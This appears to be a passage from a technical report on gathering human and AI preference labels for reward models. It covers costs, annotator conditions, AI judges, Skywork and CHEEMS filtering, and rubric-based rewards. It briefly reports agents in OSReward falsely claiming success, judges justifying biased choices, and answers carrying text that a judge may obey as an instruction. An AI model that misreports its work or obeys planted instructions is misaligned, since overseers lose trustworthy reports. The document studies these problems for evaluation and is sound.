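A single score per answer also does not show whether people are indifferent between two answers or divided over them, since the gap can be zero in both cases. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models often scored one answer above the other by almost as wide a margin on divisive pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed. They trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer, which shows how much people's opinions vary. These models identified divisive pairs better, with an AUC 0.16 higher than that of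 standard models. A developer could use this to have the policy ask what the user wants, or to apply a consistent rule on when to refuse.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should first check whether a response expresses a preference at all. They propose repeating some questions, rewording others and changing the order of the answers. What to do with a label would then depend on the kind of response behind it:

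| Kind of response | Typical sign | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| No real preference | Different answers to the same question at different times | Drop it or give it less weight |
| Preference formed on the spot | Answers that change with the wording | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Fault in the task | Answers that follow position, or different readings of a term | Fix the task or screen annotators |
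| Real preference | Stable answers across these checks | Train on it and preserve differences between people |

Checking whether annotators give the same answers on a retest would miss some faults in the task. One annotator may always read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Both would pass, and their disagreement would look like a difference in values even though they were answering different questions.

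In two public datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent annotators' ratings leaned in a particular direction rather than varying at random. Excluding the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The choice of annotators therefore matters, but these changes don't show that the remaining verdicts are better. A majority changes more easily when fewer people are left, and the filter may remove people whose views differ from the rest.

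The contrast with the Reddit summaries suggests that the choice between the two views depends on the kind of disagreement. If mistakes are roughly random, as they seem to have been for the summaries, noisy labels are worth keeping and majority votes help. If mistakes lean one way, as in the harm ratings, more labels of the same kind will only reinforce the reward model's error. If people consistently hold different opinions, the model needs to be able to represent more than one. Developers can't tell which case applies from a single label per pair, so they need several people to judge at least a sample of pairs, and some of those people to judge them twice.

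## How much labour and money it takes

Having three people judge each of 100,000 pairs takes about 5,000 hours if each judgement takes a minute. That is two and a half years of full-time work for one person, at 2,000 hours a year. If annotators need five minutes, because the answers are long or they have to explain their choices, the same dataset takes 25,000 hours. The cost varies even more. Reported pay for training AI in 2026 ran from about $16 an hour for simple tagging to several hundred dollars for lawyers and doctors.

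### From one judgement to a whole dataset

The basic estimate multiplies three numbers:

hours = pairs × judgements per pair × minutes per judgement ÷ 60

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports how long 32 professional annotators took to compare pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Choosing the first reply, the second or "neutral" took just under a minute on average. The annotators then watched a replay of their work and explained their reasoning aloud, which added about five minutes per comparison. Over the study's 4,200 judgements, the choices took about 66 hours and the explanations about 341.

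One minute is a low figure for most projects. It excludes training and pauses of more than 30 seconds, and the texts were short. By comparison, a conversation in Anthropic's helpfulness data, together with both replies, averages about 340 tokens by the counts in *Llama 2*, or roughly 250 words, which take most people a minute just to read. The annotators also chose "neutral" 31% of the time for helpfulness and 44% for harmlessness. If a developer drops those labels, the time per remaining label rises to 83 seconds for helpfulness and 100 for harmlessness.

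Discarded pairs and checking add to the total. Nvidia's filters for *HelpSteer2-Preference* removed roughly 30% of the pairs. A developer who expects the same loss has to pay for judgements on 143,000 pairs to end up with 100,000, which raises the 5,000 hours to about 7,100. Rechecking one judgement in five at the same speed brings the total to about 8,600. Some projects check far more. *HelpSteer* required at least two reviews of every annotation, and two reviews double the labour if each takes half as long as the original work.

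### What documented projects needed

Developers often publish the size of a dataset but not the hours spent making it. Reading time gives a rough lower limit. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for Llama 2, with answers averaging 234 tokens. Reading two answers of that length takes about 1.4 minutes, so reading every pair once takes about 33,000 hours. The annotators also had to write the prompts and decide which answer was better.

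Meta spent much less effort on written answers. Its engineers stopped at 27,540 after finding that a small, careful set worked better than millions of examples from outside sources. They also found that the trained model's own answers were often as good as the written ones, so they put more of the annotators' time into comparisons.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* has far fewer pairs, 40,476, but each took more work. Three to five people judged each pair, and each person wrote a reason of 10 to 50 words. The earlier conversation and the two answers together average about 6,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 English words, which take four minutes to read. At that rate, reading alone would take 8,000 to 13,500 hours.

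More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part, compared with about 200 Americans for *HelpSteer* about a year and a half earlier. Each of the 6,400 contributed an average of only about 19 to 32 judgements on the published pairs, so recruitment and training are a large part of the cost. If each annotator needed an hour to learn the guidelines, training would add 6,400 hours, equal to between half and four-fifths of the reading time.

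Records of AI agents take longer still. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, built a test from records of AI models operating computers and phones by clicking and typing. Annotators had to decide whether the model had completed its task. The work went through several stages:

1. Three annotators, from a group of six computer-science graduate students, judged each of 1,128 records independently and wrote down their reasons.
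2. They disagreed on 282 records, a quarter of the total. Two senior reviewers examined each of these together and decided.
3. The reviewers discarded 109 records with other faults, which left 1,019.
4. To select an especially hard subset, the reviewers re-examined 373 records. They found that 18 still had the wrong label.

All of this took about 800 hours, or 47 minutes for each record kept. That excludes setting up the software and writing about 1,500 candidate tasks, about 800 of which passed review. At the same rate, 100,000 records would take about 78,500 hours, or 39 years of full-time work for one person. Each verdict covered a single record, so comparing two could take about twice as long.

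| Project | Items judged | People per item | Total hours | Minutes per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 1.4 million pairs | at least 1 | 33,000 (reading only, estimated) | 1.4 |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | 40,476 pairs | 3 to 5 | 8,000 to 13,500 (reading only, estimated) | 12 to 20 |
| *PERSONAJUDGE*, with spoken reasons | 1,400 pairs | 3 | 407 (measured) | 17 |
| *OSReward* | 1,128 records | 3, plus reviewers | 800 (reported) | 43 |

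### Why each item takes longer than it used to

The average conversation leading up to the answers grew from 711 characters in *HelpSteer2-Preference* to 2,638 in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, published about half a year later. The answers grew by only 14%. Nvidia's researchers suggest that people kept their requests simple when they used the weak chatbots of early 2023, and most of the newer dataset's prompts come from later conversations.

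With agents, the annotator also has to establish what happened. A record in *OSReward* can run to 100 steps, each with a screenshot, the model's reasoning and its action. The last screen may look right despite an earlier error, and the model may report success when it has failed. Sun and colleagues also counted a correct answer as a failure if the model had guessed it instead of finding it on the computer. To catch these cases, the annotator has to go through the whole record. Failed attempts took more reading because they tended to be longer than successful ones.

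Easy errors have become rare as well. Suppose an annotator takes four minutes to check each answer and needs to find one with a real fault. This takes 16 minutes on average if a quarter of answers have faults, but 200 minutes if only 2% do. One worker with a master's degree in linguistics, who was paid to find questions that a model could not answer, used to complete three or four a week. By late 2025, the model could find the right papers on obscure theories and Indigenous languages, and the worker struggled to complete even one a week.

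Spotting the remaining errors often takes specialist knowledge. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Nvidia used separate groups of annotators for science, code and 13 languages other than English, and a different company, Translated, supplied the language group. Specialists are harder to find and cost more per hour, and a developer can't move them to tasks outside their field when work in it runs out. They aren't necessarily slower, though. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* typically compared two legal answers in about two minutes.

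### The companies that supply annotators

Most AI developers hire annotators through intermediaries. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) names Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing as companies that recruit bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors to train AI. According to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026), Surge AI reached a valuation of $25 billion in 2025, and Mercor, founded in 2023, was valued at $10 billion. The Turkish news site Bianet reports that by June 2026 Mercor was in talks to raise money at a valuation of $20 billion, and its annualized revenue had reached about $2 billion, up from $760 million four months earlier.

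Most figures for the number of workers come from the companies. Scale AI claims more than 700,000 people with degrees. Mercor hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025. It says it pays 30,000 people a total of more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). A count of registered people doesn't show how many are working, because many are waiting for a project.

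Pay depends mostly on the person's profession. One Mercor project to tag short videos paid $21 an hour and later $16. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* lists rates of up to $45 for a video editor, $150 for a poet and $250 for a dermatologist. In October 2026 recruiters were offering civil rights lawyers $400, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), and a few people earn as much as $1,000.

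Advertised rates show what the best-paid people can earn, so they are a poor guide to the average. Mercor's daily total works out at about $133 per contractor, and most projects run 15 to 20 hours a week, according to Mercor's *Explore open AI roles for creatives*. That implies average pay of $33 to $62 an hour, depending on the hours worked and whether "a day" includes weekends. This is a rough estimate, since some contractors work on several projects and others hardly work at all.

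The table applies three of these rates to 100,000 pairs with three judgements each.

| Minutes per judgement | Hours | At $16 an hour | At $45 an hour | At $250 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | $80,000 | $225,000 | $1.25 million |
| 5 | 25,000 | $400,000 | $1.1 million | $6.3 million |
| 15 | 75,000 | $1.2 million | $3.4 million | $18.8 million |

The developer pays more than the contractors receive, because the intermediary adds a charge. Contractor pay of $4 million a day comes to between $1.0 billion and $1.5 billion a year, roughly half to three-quarters of Mercor's $2 billion in revenue. Each dollar paid to a contractor would then cost the developer between $1.40 and $1.90. The pay and revenue figures are from different months of a year in which revenue was rising fast, so the real ratio could be somewhat different.

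### Ideal answers with their criteria

Much of the expert work is now writing rather than choosing between two answers. In a typical project, a professional writes a request that someone in their field might make, then the ideal answer, then a detailed rubric for judging other answers to the same request. Workers say each of these tasks takes several hours, and other people then review the result. Mercor, in its advertisement *Rubrics Writer / Auditor is no longer accepting applications*, asks designers to turn work they have delivered to real clients into a brief, the standard the work had to meet and a reference answer.

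Some projects are much larger. Teams of lawyers, consultants or bankers play the staff of an imaginary company and produce a hundred or more emails, slides and forecasts. A second team then uses these documents to write tasks that the model fails, along with ideal answers and rubrics.

At four hours a task and $100 an hour, 10,000 such tasks would take 40,000 hours and cost $4 million before any review. Judging 100,000 pairs at five minutes a judgement would take less labour. A preference label applies only to the two answers that the annotator saw, but a developer can use a rubric to grade any number of new answers to the same prompt, including those of later models. Each reuse lowers the cost per graded answer. Rubrics are therefore a better investment when a developer plans many rounds of training on the same prompts, while comparisons cover more prompts for the same money.

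A rubric is useful only while the model still fails some of its criteria. Developers therefore often ask experts for tasks that the current model gets wrong, and these take experts more and more time to find.

### Conditions for the annotators

Mercor hires most people as independent contractors and warns that projects may be shortened or end early. In an account carried by Longreads (2026), the screenwriter Ruth Fowler says she was hired for and dismissed from seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor responded that it tries to give "as much notice as possible" when projects change. A consultant for the Russian company Yandex told Bianet that a team of 30 learned by email that their two-year project was over.

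The interruptions come partly from how developers use the data. A developer might order a batch of chemistry tasks, then stop the work while its engineers find out whether the batch improved the model. The developer may then want something slightly different, such as organic chemistry only, or nothing more. The intermediary wants trained people ready in case the work resumes, and keeping contractors waiting without pay costs it almost nothing.

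Waiting for tasks can take up much of the working day. A communications specialist whom Bianet calls Victoria had been paid for 20 hours a week, but after the number of people on her project tripled, she was paid for only three hours in total over her last two weeks. She spent the unpaid time refreshing the screen because others took new tasks within seconds. In April 2026 Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid waiting time, misclassification of employees as contractors, and harm from disturbing material. Mercor and Surge AI face similar lawsuits.

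Mercor's contractors must install software that tracks their time. The company says this confirms they are working during paid hours and not using AI to do the job, which it has caught some people doing. Workers object to software that monitors everything they do on their computers and asks whether they are working if they stop typing for a few minutes. They can also lose pay for time the software classes as unproductive. The recordings are also a security risk. A breach at an outside supplier exposed Mercor workers' interviews, facial data and screenshots, and led to several lawsuits in April 2026.

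Where annotators live affects their pay and bargaining power. Yandex pays specialists much less than Mercor, although Bianet found that Yandex's work was more stable and its managers more helpful. When Mercor cut pay on the video project from $21 to $16 an hour, the new rate was below the minimum wage in California and some other states, but people there still accepted it. If annotators organise for better pay, the work may move to a cheaper country, since nearly all of it is done online.

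Many annotators are also teaching a model to do what they used to do for a living. Katie Williams, a video editor in Houston who captions and rates videos for Mercor, jokes with friends about training AI to take her job, according to an article in Mint. A Mercor spokeswoman replied that many of its experts already see AI as inevitable in their fields and feel responsible for making it accurate. Other annotators are glad of the work because it is flexible and some of it pays well. One playwright was earning $10,000 a month.

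### How haste lowers the quality of the data

Paying annotators per comparison rewards speed. If each comparison pays $1, an annotator who spends one minute on each earns $60 an hour, while one who spends two more minutes on each to check doubtful facts earns $20 an hour. Their labels look the same in the dataset, so only later checks can show which annotator did the better work. Hurried annotators are also likely to rely more on shortcuts, such as judging answers by their length and formatting.

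Hourly pay removes this incentive, but a strict time limit brings it back. On Victoria's project, the client sharply reduced the time allowed for each task, and workers who went over the limit weren't paid for the task, so stopping to look up a source put that payment at risk. Another contractor, a retail expert, had to write requests that a model would fail. The target time fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She switched off the tracking software, asked chatbots how to write a request they couldn't answer, and had another chatbot make the result sound more human, so the developer received partly machine-written text after paying for a retail expert's knowledge.

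Rushing annotators can waste money even when nobody cheats. Suppose annotators are right 80% of the time when they take three minutes, and 70% when they take half as long. A majority of three careful annotators is right about 90% of the time, for nine minutes of work in total. Matching that takes nine hurried annotators and thirteen and a half minutes. Adding annotators also can't correct a mistake that they all share.

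Workers' accounts show how time limits can damage data, but not how often this happens or how much worse the resulting reward models are. A developer could find out cheaply by giving the same pairs to two groups with different time limits and comparing their choices with those of experts who have no limit.

Recorded times may be unreliable for setting those limits. Some contractors read the instructions with the tracker switched off, or finish slow tasks without pay, because they fear dismissal if they go over the limit. A task with a three-hour limit that took four hours is then recorded as three, and the next budget and time limit are based on that figure.

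## Handing the comparisons to AI models

An AI judge can compare the same two answers 32 times for one or two cents, while one careful comparison by a person costs between ten cents and several dollars. A few hundred dollars' worth of AI labels can greatly improve an untrained model. They add much less to a reward model that is already good, unless human labels guide them.

### How an AI judge labels a pair

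Engineers give an AI judge a prompt, two answers and a description of what makes an answer good, then ask it to rank the answers. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) labelled more than 200,000 pairs this way in *Human or Synthetic?*. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the prompts, playing a different character each time, and gave two answers to each. Qwen3-32B then ranked each pair 32 times, with the answers in random order. The researchers marked the answer with more votes as preferred and dropped ties, which made up less than 1% of pairs.

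The order of the answers has to vary because judges often favour an answer for its position. Suppose a judge picks the better answer 90% of the time when it comes first, but only 50% of the time when it comes second. In random order, the better answer wins 70% of single votes and about 99% of 32-vote majorities. The PARED experiments used a method that needs only two votes, asking the judge once in each order and counting a changed verdict as a tie.

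Nearly all of the money went to judging. For about 105,000 helpfulness pairs, writing the conversations cost $16 and the votes cost $1,053. One vote per pair would have cost about $33 in total. On average, 92% of the votes on a helpfulness pair matched the majority, as did 88% of the votes on a summary pair. The labels are therefore stable, but they could still be wrong, because a judge can repeat the same mistake.

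### Biases and circular training

Showing the answers in random order does not correct other known biases, such as favouring long answers or text that resembles the judge's own, and repeated votes make these biases worse. If a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, then, excluding ties, a majority of 32 votes will pick it about 90% of the time.

The judge's bias then passes to the reward model and the policy, just as a filter's bias does. If the same judge also tests the policy, answers that fit its bias will score higher, and this will look like progress. Testing with a different model helps only to the extent that the two models' biases differ, and they may have been trained on much of the same text.

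Banerjee and colleagues tested their policies with a different judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and two of the researchers compared its verdicts with their own choices. On helpfulness, its verdicts matched theirs 72% and 76% of the time, and the two researchers agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summaries, the verdicts matched 78% and 66% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 60% of the time. The judge therefore seems to predict one researcher's choices about as well as the other researcher does. But they compared only 50 pairs per task, so each figure could be off by more than 10 points, and they did not check the labels from Qwen3-32B in the same way.

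### Skywork-Reward-V2: human labels as a guide

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started with 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public datasets. Over 99% of the pairs contained text written by AI models. Every pair already had a label, often a poor one, so the task was to decide which labels to keep, drop or reverse.

The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. AI models began by writing notes on each pair, covering the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what the user would want, and how to judge these particular answers. Each round then combined four kinds of work:

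1. Annotators checked some of the pairs with the help of these notes. They had to look up factual claims in a search engine and have an AI model run any code. They could consult AI models on other points too, but had to make the final decision themselves. They discarded pairs with no clear winner.
2. The engineers trained a reward model on the AI-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-checked ones.
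3. For each human-checked pair that the reward model got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. If it was right with probability p, they retrieved up to 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, which is four at p = 0.6 and one at p = 0.95.
4. Several AI models labelled the retrieved pairs, with up to eight similar human-labelled pairs in their instructions as worked examples. Each model voted several times, and the engineers merged the votes across models so that no single model's bias would decide the label.

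The second stage filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without annotators. The engineers trained a second reward model, the "gold" model, on human-checked pairs alone. They kept a pair if its original label agreed with the gold model and with either the best reward model from the first stage or the AI judges. They used the judges only when the best reward model disagreed with the label, which saved most of the cost of judging.

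About 26 million pairs remained. A reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on them with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, averaged 85.8 on seven tests of reward models. The best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. When the researchers reversed the labels on the 14 million rejected pairs and added them to the training data, the smaller model's average rose to 88.6.

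Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels in total. The researchers estimated the cost at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, or $8,000 to $80,000 overall, but some of the annotators were researchers who worked unpaid.

### How much the people contributed

Liu and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately in the first of the eight rounds, because repeating the whole process for each test would have taken too long. Adding pairs that only AI judges had checked raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. Having people check the pairs raised it by 2.3 points. Using AI judges that were shown similar human-labelled examples raised the score by 0.9 points compared with using AI judges that weren't.

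A separate experiment varied what the annotators had to work with:

| What annotators could use | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 71.0 | |
| Prompt and two answers only | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| AI-written notes as well | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Notes, search engines, AI models and detailed rules | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The annotators labelled a different set of pairs under each condition, and reward models trained on the three sets beforehand had already differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from bare comparisons may therefore not be real. The pairs already had labels, and a quick opinion helps only if it is more reliable than the label it replaces. The 3.2-point gain is too large to be explained by differences between the sets. It suggests that a developer gets more from paying annotators to check the answers than from asking which one they like.

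More pairs did not make up for poor labels. In a trial with an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not raise the reward model's score. About 290,000 curated pairs were enough for the 8-billion-parameter model to beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter one.

The researchers also ran the eight rounds with no human guidance, using only AI judges and the current reward model. The table shows average scores at the start and after the last round.

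| Curation | Start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| AI only | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| With human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| AI only, with rejected labels reversed | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| With human guidance and rejected labels reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

AI curation gained about 3 points over eight rounds, so the 0.1-point gain from a single round understates its benefit. The guided version gained 8 points, though.

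A filter built from reward models could repeat its own mistakes on a larger scale. To check for this, Liu and colleagues had people judge random samples of the second stage's decisions. The judges agreed with 86% of the filter's decisions to keep a label and 92% of its decisions to reverse one. With two older reward models as the filter, the figures were 71% and 60%. This is good evidence that human labels can keep such a filter from repeating its own mistakes, at least for the kind of preference that this project's annotators recorded.

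That kind was fairly narrow. Annotators prioritised objective pairs with little controversy, threw out unclear ones and followed an AI-written guideline for each pair. AI judges working alone matched the final human labels on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones, while people without AI tools matched 81% and 76%. With human-labelled examples in their instructions, the AI judges matched 93% and 84%. The comparison is a little unfair to the people without tools, because the annotators who produced the final labels had used AI models. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss minority preferences.

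Policies trained with the new reward model also scored higher than those trained with an older Skywork reward model. On the four tests used in the BLEU experiments, Llama-3.1-8B scored 40.9 compared with 31.6, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 52.3 compared with 45.9. The older scores are identical to those in the BLEU study, and the new runs used a different, harder set of prompts, so the new reward model may not account for all of the improvement.

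### CheemsPreference: a small human set as a filter

*CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler version of the same idea for Chinese. Human annotators compared answers to 3,260 prompts, and GPT-4o compared every possible pair of answers for each of 27,861 prompts. Some of GPT-4o's verdicts were circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

The researchers trained a reward model on the human labels and kept only the GPT-4o verdicts that agreed with its scores. This removes every circle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because the reward model gives each answer a single score and the remaining verdicts all follow the order of those scores. The researchers also balanced the data so that the chosen answer was the longer one in half of the pairs. The table shows how often reward models trained on each version ranked two answers correctly.

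| Training data | Chinese, public prompts | Chinese, users' prompts | RewardBench (English) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o labels | 77.8% | 74.3% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o labels, balanced for length | 79.0% | 76.8% | 86.5% |
| GPT-4o labels, filtered | 83.7% | 82.1% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o labels, filtered and balanced | 83.7% | 82.6% | 91.7% |
| Human labels | 85.2% | 82.3% | 89.7% |
| Human labels plus filtered and balanced GPT-4o labels | 85.7% | 83.2% | 91.9% |

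Filtering GPT-4o's labels closed most of the gap between them and the human ones. With only about a ninth as many comparisons, the human set did at least as well as the filtered set on the Chinese tests, except on users' prompts, where it trailed by a negligible 0.3 points. The Chinese tests may favour the human set, since Wen and colleagues had people label the tests by the same procedure. The larger filtered set did better on the English test. Combining the two sets gave the best results on all three tests, but on the Chinese ones it improved on the human labels alone by less than a point.

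### What a fixed budget buys

*Human or Synthetic?* starts from the developer's costs. Banerjee and colleagues trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to be helpful or to summarise, first by SFT on the chosen answers and then by DPO on the pairs of chosen and rejected answers. An AI judge compared the models' answers with reference answers on 2,048 test prompts per task.

They assumed that a human-labelled pair costs $1.30. The figure comes from a 2022 paper on provoking models into harmful answers, which put the crowdworkers' pay at $60,000 or more for about 39,000 to 45,000 examples. A synthetic pair cost 1.0 cents for helpfulness and 1.9 cents for summaries, including the cost of generating the text.

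| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic helpfulness pairs | Synthetic summary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 | about 5,200 |
| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 | about 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

Synthetic data matched or beat every human source at every budget where the researchers tried both. Most of its benefit came within the first few hundred dollars, after which results levelled off or got worse. The helpfulness win rate of one model, Olmo-3-7B, fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at $1,000, and more of its answers broke off mid-sentence. With up to $1,000 of Nvidia's HelpSteer3 data, the models barely improved on their untrained versions, but $13,000 of it beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models.

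On summaries, training on human comparisons never worked as well as training on synthetic ones. Llama-3.1-8B reached a win rate of 59% with $13,000 of human comparisons and 72% with synthetic ones. Qwen-2.5-7B's win rate fell from 41% before training to 20% after 230 human pairs, then returned to 42% after 6,000 and reached 53% after 12,000, still below its synthetic result.

Data from people varied greatly in quality. Training on Stanford's Reddit pairs, which are labelled by votes, made every model less helpful, even after the researchers restricted the forums and kept only pairs with wide vote margins. Spending $13,000 on a mixture of human and synthetic data didn't help either. When 95% to 99% of the money went to human data, the mixture usually did worse than the better source alone. However, the researchers only combined the two sets and did not use the human labels to correct the synthetic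 ones.

The assumed price may be too low or too high. Banerjee and colleagues found the same pattern at prices from $1.00 to $1.60, but real costs vary more widely. Based on the reading times estimated earlier, a HelpSteer3 comparison takes 12 to 20 minutes of people's time, which costs $3.20 to $5.30 even at $16 an hour. At Skywork's 10 to 70 cents a pair, 10,000 pairs would cost only $1,000 to $7,000.

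The AI judge is a further weakness. Under its instructions, a summary had to be brief and cleanly formatted to win. Models trained on synthetic data averaged 92 tokens per summary and those trained on human data 213, so the instructions may have widened the gap in results. A general preference for longer answers does not explain the results, because the models trained on synthetic data wrote shorter ones.

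### Why the two studies seem to disagree

AI labels alone barely improved the reward model in Skywork's first round, but they beat human labels at every matched budget in *Human or Synthetic?*. Much of the difference comes from how much the models had already learned. Skywork's reward model had already trained on about 80,000 filtered pairs, and most of the new pairs contained AI-written text, often with AI labels, so further AI labels added little. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee and colleagues started from models that had hardly learned to act as assistants, so thousands of passable examples improved them a lot. Their synthetic results also levelled off early, at roughly the point where Skywork began.

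The studies also differ in what they varied, since Liu and colleagues' first-round test kept the same pool of answers and changed who checked the labels, while *Human or Synthetic?* changed both the answers and the labels. Its human summary pairs date from 2020 and contain text by Reddit users and the models of that time, while a much newer model wrote the synthetic ones. SFT trains a policy to copy the chosen text, so older answers would limit the policy even if the labels were perfect. This probably explains part of the result on summaries, where 10,000 human pairs did worse than synthetic data that had produced most of its gain by about 5,200 pairs. It also fits the better results from HelpSteer3, whose answers are recent.

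Finally, one study trained reward models and the other trained policies with DPO, and data that suits one method may not suit the other. In experiments by Melikidze and colleagues, always preferring a large model's answer to a small one's gave the best DPO result and the worst reward model. The success of cheap synthetic pairs with DPO is therefore weak evidence that they would train a good separate reward model.

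Synthetic pairs are the better choice for a developer with a few hundred dollars and an untrained model. For a reward model that has to improve on existing ones, Skywork and CheemsPreference both support paying for a limited number of careful human labels and using them to correct a much larger AI-labelled set.

### Reward models that explain themselves

Most of the reward models described so far return a number without an explanation. A generative reward model is a language model that writes out an assessment, often against a rubric, before it scores answers or chooses between them.

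Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, built such a reward without any human preference labels. Before training starts, GPT-5 writes a rubric for each prompt and gives each criterion a weight. Another model writes short programs to check exact requirements, such as a word limit. During training, a judge marks each criterion as met (1), partly met (0.5) or not met (0), and separately gives the whole answer a score out of 10. The reward is

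(rubric score + share of program checks passed + α × overall score) ÷ (2 + α)

where every part runs from 0 to 1 and α sets the weight of the overall score. Suppose an answer meets a criterion with weight 3, partly meets one with weight 2 and fails one with weight 1. Its rubric score is (3 + 1 + 0)/6 = 0.67. If it also passes one of two program checks and gets 8 out of 10 overall, then with α = 1 the reward is (0.67 + 0.5 + 0.8)/3 = 0.66.

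On RewardBench 2, this reward scored 85.1, slightly above the 84.1 of Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model. On RM-Bench, which tests whether style misleads a reward model, it scored 91.1, below Skywork's 92.8. The rubric alone scored 77.0 on RewardBench 2 and the overall score alone 80.0, but the two together reached 84.7. A rubric can catch a broken instruction that a single overall impression misses, but it can miss how the parts of an answer fit together.

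The same paper compared the rewards in otherwise identical training runs. The policy's average on three tests rose from 40.3 to 49.9 with the combined reward and to 44.2 with Skywork's model. Nearly all of the combined reward's advantage came from two tests of following exact instructions, which suit the program checks. On the writing test, the two rewards led to almost the same score, 59.3 and 58.7.

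A judge's written reasoning may also be less trustworthy than it looks. A judge can pick the winner by length and then mark every criterion in that answer's favour. Chen, Zhao and colleagues measured this on Nvidia's HelpSteer3 data in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026). They used a model to turn people's written feedback into reference criteria and verdicts, and trained a judge with 4 or 8 billion parameters to write criteria, compare the answers on each and pick a winner.

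| Training | Correct winner | Correct verdicts on matching criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating a larger model's assessments | 72.8% | 58.6% |
| Then rewarding only the correct winner | 74.9% | 54.3% |
| Then rewarding the criterion verdicts and guiding the choice of criteria too | 76.7% | 65.8% |

Rewarding the judge only for its final choice made it better at picking the winning answer but worse at explaining why that answer won. To correct this, the researchers trained a separate model, which was given one criterion at a time without the final verdict, and rewarded the judge for agreeing with it. Even then, about a third of the verdicts on individual criteria were wrong, so the explanations will often mislead an engineer using them to find what is wrong with an answer.

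*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has the judge list the differences between two answers before it writes any criteria, and mark each as important or superficial. In the training examples, the model that wrote the criteria was given only the prompt and this list, so it could not invent criteria to suit an answer it already preferred. During reinforcement learning, the judge gets a reward only if it picks the right winner, and the reward is larger the better its differences and criteria match the reference evidence.

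Neither method has outperformed a good reward model that only returns numbers. With 8 billion parameters, the judge from *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* scored 87.2 on RewardBench and 75.7 on RM-Bench, and RIGHTDIFF scored 86.1 and 76.1. Skywork's model of the same size scored 96.4 and 92.8 and is much faster. Explanations are worth the extra computing mainly when someone will check them or the criteria differ from prompt to prompt.

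### The work left for people

Someone still has to decide what counts as a good answer. A model can draft the criteria, and people who checked 500 of Skywork's AI-written guidelines rated them 4.0 out of 5 on average. But a model asked for criteria tends to list what usually matters, so a hospital that wants every answer about medicines to mention its own emergency number has to specify that requirement.

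People also have to supply labels that the developer can trust. Liu and colleagues suggest budgeting 50 cents for a human-checked pair, 5 cents for a pair labelled by guided AI judges and 1 cent for a pair that goes through the automatic filter. At those prices, $50,000 would pay for 50,000 human-checked pairs, 200,000 labelled by guided judges and 1.5 million filtered automatically. The human-checked pairs would make up 3% of the data and half the cost.

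Auditing takes little labour by comparison. If people agree with 86% of a random sample of 400 labels, the rate of agreement across the whole dataset is very likely between about 82% and 90%, whether it contains ten thousand pairs or ten million. Separate samples of the kept, reversed and discarded pairs would show where the filter goes wrong. The programs that check exact requirements also need review. Weng and colleagues recommend running them in isolation with limited permissions, and warn that an answer may contain text that the judge treats as an instruction.

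People who audit AI-generated labels will miss any mistake they share with the AI models. Skywork's annotators could consult many of the models that produced the automatic labels, which made the annotators more accurate on facts and code but less independent. At least some auditors should therefore work without AI models, as Nvidia's HelpSteer3 annotators did.

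## Testing the reward model and collecting again

Developers have to check whether the reward model learned to recognise quality. They usually start by measuring its accuracy on held-out pairs, which are comparisons kept out of training. For *Llama 2*, Meta's engineers set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch. Their helpfulness reward model matched the annotators' choices on 63.2% of the held-out helpfulness pairs, compared with 58.6% for GPT-4.

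An accuracy figure means little by itself, because it depends on how hard the pairs are. The same reward model scored 80.0% on Stanford's Reddit comments and 72.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness data. Wrong labels also limit the accuracy any reward model can reach.

A more serious problem is that the same annotators usually label both the training pairs and the held-out ones. Anthropic's annotators liked answers with web addresses, whether or not the addresses worked. A reward model that learned this preference would agree with them on the held-out pairs too. Suppose the preference makes annotators choose the worse answer in 5% of pairs, and all their other labels are correct. A reward model that has learned this preference can score 100%, while one that always picks the better answer scores 95%.

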